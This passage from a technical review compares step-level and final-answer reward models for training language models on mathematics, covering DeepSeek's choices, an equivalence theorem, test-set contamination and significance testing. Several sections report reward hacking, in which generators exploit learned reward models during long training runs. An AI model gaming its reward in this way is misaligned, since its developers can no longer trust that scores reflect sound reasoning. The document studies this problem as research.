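| Format, then final answers | 76.0% | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Format, then final answers and step checks | 76.3% | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The extra rewards did not improve accuracy, but without them, 38% of solutions ended in an answer that didn't follow from the reasoning. Since 24% of answers were wrong, at least 14% of all solutions had a correct answer that didn't follow from the reasoning, if both figures cover the same solutions.

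This comparison avoids the main problem with Palandye's. Checking whether 12 × 4 equals 46 takes a calculator and no reference solution, so the step arm received little or no extra human-written information. But the checks cover only arithmetic, so they pass 46 − 30 = 16 after the mistake in the apple problem, and would pass a correct multiplication of two irrelevant numbers. The step arm was also trained to improve exactly the two quality measures, so the gains show that the training worked, but not that the reasoning improved in every respect.

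A parallel experiment on chess partly answers that objection. Accuracy was again nearly equal for Qwen3-8B, at 53.4% and 53.6%, but the model chose the move it had itself rated best in 72% of positions with outcome rewards and 98% with step checks. Three other language models then rated the written analysis at nearly equal accuracy, and they also scored the version with step checks higher, at 3.4 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale. That test has its own confound, because its outcome-only model had not learned the structured format, and the format alone could account for some of the higher ratings for clarity and completeness.

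### DeepSeek's decision against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", though people often cite the company as evidence that step-level rewards don't work in large-scale training. DeepSeek had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. It instead used rules that checked the answer and its format to supply the reward.

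DeepSeek had also tried PRMs early in the project and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the company's reasons: a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining.

These are sensible engineering reasons, but DeepSeek's report describes a choice made after early attempts with particular PRMs, not a controlled comparison. A controlled comparison would need two runs that differ only in the reward, with both scores published. R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. This is excellent evidence that final-answer rewards can be enough for large gains, but it doesn't show how step rewards would have changed the result.

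The argument about reward hacking also applies to outcome reward models (ORMs). DeepSeek compared learned reward models with fixed rules, which is a separate question from whether to supervise steps or final answers. Kim's arithmetic checks reward individual steps without using a learned model, and DeepMind trained its ORM without step labels.

Training with DeepMind's ORM produced a better generator than training with a direct answer check, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's experience. The length of training may explain the difference. DeepMind ran at most five rounds of imitation, and updating the reward model between rounds made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a run that long gives a generator far more opportunity to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. In a later training stage for the full R1 model, DeepSeek used learned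 reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. A short comparison could therefore miss an advantage of fixed rules that appears only later in training.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie comes up in this debate as a proof that step labels are unnecessary. Its setting is a fixed set of N solutions, each with H steps. Under process supervision the learner sees a reward for every step, and under outcome supervision only their sum. The proof turns the second case into the first. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals, then uses it to fill in the missing values. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

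|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / N).

J(π) is the policy's true average reward, Ĵ(π) is the average according to the fitted function, and M is the number of candidates. The symbol ≲ omits a constant. C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over all situations and steps, of how often π reaches the situation and takes the step, divided by how often the policy that produced the data does so. Standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so under this coverage assumption outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in H.

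Totals are enough, which is surprising because errors could cancel. The fitted function might overrate the second step by 0.3 and underrate the fifth by the same amount, leaving the total correct. The proof shows that such errors can't remain large if many solutions pass through the same intermediate state. Some of those solutions will have the same second half but a different first half, so their totals will be wrong.

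Written mathematics rarely has such shared states. When a language model writes one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that C then essentially becomes a ratio for whole solutions. If a trained generator is twice as likely as the original to choose each of ten steps in some solution, C is at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 100 such steps, it is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Process supervision's guarantee weakens in the same way, so the relative claim still holds, but neither guarantee is then of much practical use.

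The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, which rules out false positives. We therefore can't use the result to determine which kind of supervision gives sounder reasoning when the two sets of labels disagree.

The theorem covers a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning usually collects new solutions during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under a related coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes only about d². Whether outcome feedback is enough therefore depends on the structure of the problem, and no one has shown which case mathematical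 reasoning resembles.

Even where the conditions hold, the upper bound on the number of solutions needed grows with H³, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps, though the true number may be much lower. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to find the best-fitting reward function. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Ordinary GRPO plausibly has such a limitation, since it gives every step in a solution the same credit. A developer who uses it may benefit from step rewards that a better algorithm would make unnecessary.

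## Contaminated benchmarks and the choice of test problems

As Lightman and colleagues collected labels on several solutions to each training problem, they began to worry that their reward models would overfit to MATH's 7,500 training problems. They therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000, and tested only on the remaining 500. They chose these 500 uniformly at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels is close to that of the full test set. Other researchers now use the same 500 problems under the name MATH-500.

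### Training problems inside the test set

Under the new split, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset draws on 90% of the 5,000 original MATH test problems. A study that trains a PRM on this dataset and reports accuracy on all 5,000 is therefore testing mostly on training problems.

A leak of this kind can look like an advantage for step labels. Suppose the kind of label makes no difference, and any reward model picks the right answer for 75% of new problems and 80% of problems in its training set. On the full test set, a PRM trained on OpenAI's dataset would score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5%, while an ORM trained on MATH's original training problems would score 75%. On MATH-500, both would score 75%.

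Zhang and colleagues avoided the leak by removing overlaps with their test set from OpenAI's dataset before training on it. ProcessBench also includes a subset built from MATH problems, so a PRM trained on OpenAI's data needs the same check for overlap with that subset.

### Whether contamination affects both arms alike

Pretraining data is much harder to check for contamination. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that people discuss MATH test problems online and that some of these problems probably reached their models. They filtered their 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training text by searching for matching word sequences, but this could miss reworded problems. Their main defence is that contamination should inflate every method's score similarly and leave comparisons between methods "mostly unaffected".

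Contamination that helps both arms can still shrink the gap between them. Suppose the PRM picks the right answer for 75% of new problems and the ORM for 70%, and both reach 95% on problems with memorized answers. If memorized problems make up 30% of the test set, the PRM will score 81% and the ORM 77.5%, so the gap will be 3.5 points instead of five.

Contamination may also help the two arms unequally. An ORM needs only the final answer, so if its backbone has memorized that the profit in the apple problem is $18, the ORM can reject a solution ending in $16 without evaluating any of the steps. A PRM also has to score the earlier steps, and the memorized answer directly helps only with the last one. If the PRM reached only 85% on memorized problems, its overall score in the example would be 78%, half a point above the ORM's.

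The bias could also favour the PRM. Websites often publish full solutions with the problems, and a backbone that has memorised a solution could use it to check steps. Some PRMs also give the final step a lot of weight, which would let them use a memorised answer much as an ORM does. Testing both arms on the original problems and on copies with different numbers could show which arm benefits more.

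OpenAI's PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator almost never solved, such as simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator got right 0.1% of the time. OpenAI's team takes these low success rates as further evidence that the generator had not seen the problems.

That is better evidence about the generator than about the reward models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies, but the gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. For heavily contaminated models, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 also cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because a single wrong token can stop a model from reciting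 the rest of a memorized text.

OpenAI sampled its ORM's training solutions at a temperature of 1. A generator might therefore fail to reproduce a solution from its pretraining data, while a reward model pretrained on the same data could still recognise a short final answer. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Schaeffer and colleagues trained had only 344 million parameters.

### Replacing the steps

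In the test mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues replaced every step of each solution except the last with steps from other solutions. This helps test whether ORMs rely on remembered answers, because an ORM that only compared the last step with a remembered answer would have scored the altered solutions as highly as before. Performance fell significantly for both the discriminative and the generative ORMs, and it fell further with the 7-billion-parameter backbone than with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

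The result rules out pure recall, but an ORM that relied on memory for some problems and on the steps for others would also have done worse. Steps from unrelated solutions also make the text incoherent, and an ORM might score it lower for that without checking any reasoning. A stricter test would change the numbers in a problem and its solution so that the memorized answer becomes wrong.

Memorization is a particular concern here because DeepSeek had fine-tuned both backbones from Qwen2.5-Math, and the evidence that MATH-500 leaked into pretraining is strongest for the Qwen family.

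### What Qwen models remember

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they could write the rest of the question word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
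| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from these incomplete questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen models, Qwen scored 2.0%. Mathematical skill can't explain this difference, because the missing text often contains the actual question.

A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen, especially if only a few words are missing. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. With 80% of the problem given, exact matching wrongly flagged 8.6% of cases, partly because many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n". With 60% or less given, it flagged none, so Wu's main result holds up.

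Anand also measured the share of MATH-500 problems that one model could nearly complete when given 60% of the text but models from other families could not. The share was 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and between 0.6% and 1.6% for two Qwen3 models, an Olmo model and the two DeepSeek models that Lee's team used as backbones. The low figures for the DeepSeek models do not prove that they are uncontaminated. The larger one was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed more than half of MATH-500, and the fine-tuning may have removed its ability to recite problems but not its ability to recall their answers.

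The evidence on other models is mixed. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models memorised problems much as Qwen2.5 did, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found the same for Qwen3-8B. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anand's, because Anand tested only smaller Qwen3 models. Llama may not be a clean control either. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 14.8% for its reference model, Pythia-1.4B. The paper suggests that memorisation may explain why its own reasoning methods brought only modest gains on MATH and GSM8K.

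Contamination can be even more misleading when researchers compare rewards for training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably. It also rose when they rewarded popular but wrong answers. Neither reward produced a lasting improvement in Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

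Part of Qwen's improvement came from adapting to the prompt format. The untrained model did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and training recovered the lost accuracy. Besides differing in contamination, the arithmetic experiment used another kind of problem and gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Yan and colleagues provide separate evidence of memorization. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but got worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both.

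If a random reward can raise the score, a study comparing step rewards with answer rewards on these models needs a random-reward arm. The PURE experiments described earlier also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a random-reward run would have shown how much of the gain from answer checks or from the PRM depended on supervision.

### Exams newer than the training data

OpenAI also tested its large reward models on exams released after it had compiled its pretraining data. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question.

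| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The paper's text reports 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The ORM's scores in those rows average 63.5% rather than the printed 63.8%, which would be right if the chemistry score were 70.0% instead of a repeat of the calculus score. Both discrepancies are too small to matter.

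The PRM led by 9.1 points on the 234 new questions, well above the six or so that the earlier rule of thumb requires for a set of that size. If contamination had created the PRM's lead on MATH-500, the lead should have shrunk on new questions, so this result is good evidence that the PRM's advantage doesn't depend on leaked problems.

But most of the lead comes from the AP exams. The PRM answered about 21 more questions correctly than the ORM, and only three or four of those were from the AMC, the high-school competition that most resembles MATH. The AMC gap of 4.1 points is far below the roughly 11 needed for 84 questions. On the AP exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting in all three subjects. Two of those subjects were physics and chemistry, and both reward models were trained on solutions to mathematics problems, so the overall gap partly measures how well each model transfers to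 other subjects.

The exam results also can't show whether contamination hid part of the PRM's advantage on MATH-500. The lead was larger on the exams, but the subjects and the number of samples also differed.

### How much chance can explain

A score of 78% on 500 problems has a standard error of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points. Another random draw of 500 similar problems could easily have given a score anywhere from 74% to 82%.

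As noted earlier, a comparison of two reward models on the same problems can be more precise than this suggests. Only the discordant problems affect the gap, meaning those that exactly one of the two gets right. Suppose the PRM alone is right on 60 of 500 problems and the ORM alone on 31. The PRM's lead is 29 problems, or 5.8 points, the same as in OpenAI's large comparison. With b = 60, c = 31 and N = 500, the standard error of the lead is

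√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = 0.019,

again about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 9.5 points.

By McNemar's test, 91 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 31 about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

OpenAI's published accuracies limit how many problems each model alone could have gotten right, though the exact counts can't be calculated from them. At 78.2% and 72.4%, the PRM got 109 problems wrong and the ORM 138. If the two never failed on the same problem, these discordant problems would split 138 to 109, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance between 7% and 8% of the time. In practice, two reward models ranking the same solutions will both fail on many hard problems, so the evidence for a difference between them is almost certainly stronger than that.

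DeepMind's gap of 0.7 points is about nine of 1,319 problems. Uesato and colleagues report error rates that correspond to about 195 failures for the ORM and 186 for the PRM. A lead of nine would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if the models disagreed on at most 17 problems, with 13 failed by the ORM alone and 4 by the PRM alone. Both models would then have to fail the same 182 other problems, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models, even if one started from the other's weights.

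### Difficulty and headroom

The choice between two reward models matters on a problem only if its sampled solutions include both right and wrong answers. Suppose a PRM beats an ORM by ten points on such problems. If they make up 20% of the test set, the overall gap will be two points, which would look like a tie with 500 problems in total. If they make up 80%, the gap will be eight points, and the same PRM will clearly win.

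A problem that is useless for a comparison with few samples can be informative in one with many. If a generator solves a problem 0.1% of the time, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including a correct solution, while OpenAI's 1,860 samples have an 84% chance.

Lightman and colleagues divided their test problems into five bands according to how often the generator solved them. The PRM was ahead in every band, which makes it less likely that their result depended on an unusually hard set of problems. In the easiest band, only the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples rose. Each band has only about 100 problems, however, and a gap of nearly ten points could be chance when accuracy is around 50%, so the differences between bands are much less certain than the overall lead.

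Easy tests leave little room for any reward model to help. The table gives the results for each test in the best-of-8 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

| Test | Majority voting | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 98.1% | 1.4 |
| College Math | 47.8% | 52.6% | 4.8 |
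| MATH | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 72.5% | 80.5% | 8.0 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2% | 49.3% | 8.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.4% | 59.6% | 15.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 73.8% | 90.5% | 16.7 |

On GSM8K, a perfect reward model could improve on majority voting by only about 18 problems. The team's first three PRMs scored between 96.8% and 96.9% there, but between 41.0% and 44.0% on OlympiadBench. Scores on College Math are also low, but a better reward model couldn't raise them much, because the generator usually fails all eight attempts at the problems it can't solve, leaving no right answer to choose.

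On an easy test, a reward model has little room to improve on majority voting, but it can still lose points by rejecting correct answers that majority voting would have kept. Such a test may therefore reveal a bad reward model without identifying a good one.

In DeepMind's 2022 comparison, majority voting with the fine-tuned generator failed on 22.3% of GSM8K problems, which left much more room for improvement than recent generators do. Lack of headroom therefore can't explain the near-tie DeepMind found between step-level and final-answer supervision, though it can often explain one found on GSM8K with a recent generator.

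### Choosing a model on the test set

Researchers can also bias a result by using the test problems to choose which version of a model to report. Uesato and colleagues did this when they kept the best of five rounds of reinforcement learning.

If all five versions have a true error rate of 13%, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference between any two of them on 1,319 problems. As a rough estimate, the version that scores best will then appear, on average, about 0.8 points better than it really is. Successive rounds of the same training run probably make similar mistakes, which would reduce this overestimate.

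DeepMind selected both its ORM-trained and its PRM-trained generators this way, so the selection favours neither on average. It does bias the comparison with the generator that had no reinforcement learning, which had no extra versions to choose from. It also makes the 0.2-point difference between the two trained generators even less meaningful. The reranking comparison avoids the problem because the team chose its reward models by their loss on separate validation data.

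DeepMind could also have used the 256 validation problems it had set aside to choose the round. The choice would have been noisier with so few problems, but the test score would have been unbiased. The scoring thresholds that other teams tuned on part of ProcessBench raise the same issue.

### When two test sets disagree

Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, show how much the result of a comparison can depend on the test set. They fine-tuned four language models on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla, once to write only the final answer and once to write a worked solution first, using solutions written by GPT-5.4. Both versions train the models to imitate text, and neither labels steps as right or wrong, so the study is closer to DeepMind's fine-tuning on worked solutions than to a comparison of a PRM with an ORM.

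The models were tested on 291 problems from the same collection as the training data and on up to 432 problems from Bangladeshi school textbooks. "Original" in the table means the model before fine-tuning.

| Model | Same collection: original | Answer only | Worked solution | Textbooks: original | Answer only | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 68.8% | 46.5% | 66.7% |
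| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.2% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 58.6% | 37.7% | 65.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.2% | 48.8% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 26.2% | 49.8% |
| GanitLLM-4B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 48.1% | 67.2% | 45.1% | 72.1% |

Worked solutions did not significantly improve three of the four models on problems from the same collection, but on the textbook problems they beat answer-only training by 20 to 28 points for all four. A paper that used only one of these tests would have concluded either that worked solutions rarely help or that they help greatly, depending on the test.

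Much of the textbook gap arises because answer-only training left three models well below their original accuracy. Training on worked solutions only roughly preserved the Qwen model's original accuracy. On the first test, the Qwen model also wrote an average of 383 tokens per problem after training on worked solutions, compared with 23 after training on answers alone. Some of the benefit of worked solutions may therefore come from having more tokens in which to calculate.

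Ali and Hossain checked the textbook problems against their training set for exact copies, close matches and problems that differed only in their numbers, and found no real overlap, but that check doesn't cover pretraining data. The tests probably differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, since every original model scored much higher on the textbook problems. The mix of problems also affects the results. For the Qwen model, worked solutions led by 16 points on one-step textbook problems and 37 points on three-step ones, so a test with longer problems would have shown a larger gap.

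McNemar's test, a paired significance test, can show that two particular trained models differ, but only repeated training runs can show whether the training method is responsible. In the study, the two versions of the Qwen model disagreed on 100 problems on the first test, and these split 53 to 47 in favour of answer-only training, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.62). The two versions of GanitLLM also disagreed on 100 problems, but these split 77 to 23 in favour of worked solutions. When the team retrained both versions of the Qwen model with another random seed, the answer-only lead grew from 2.1 to 11.0 points, and the same test gave p = 0.0001.
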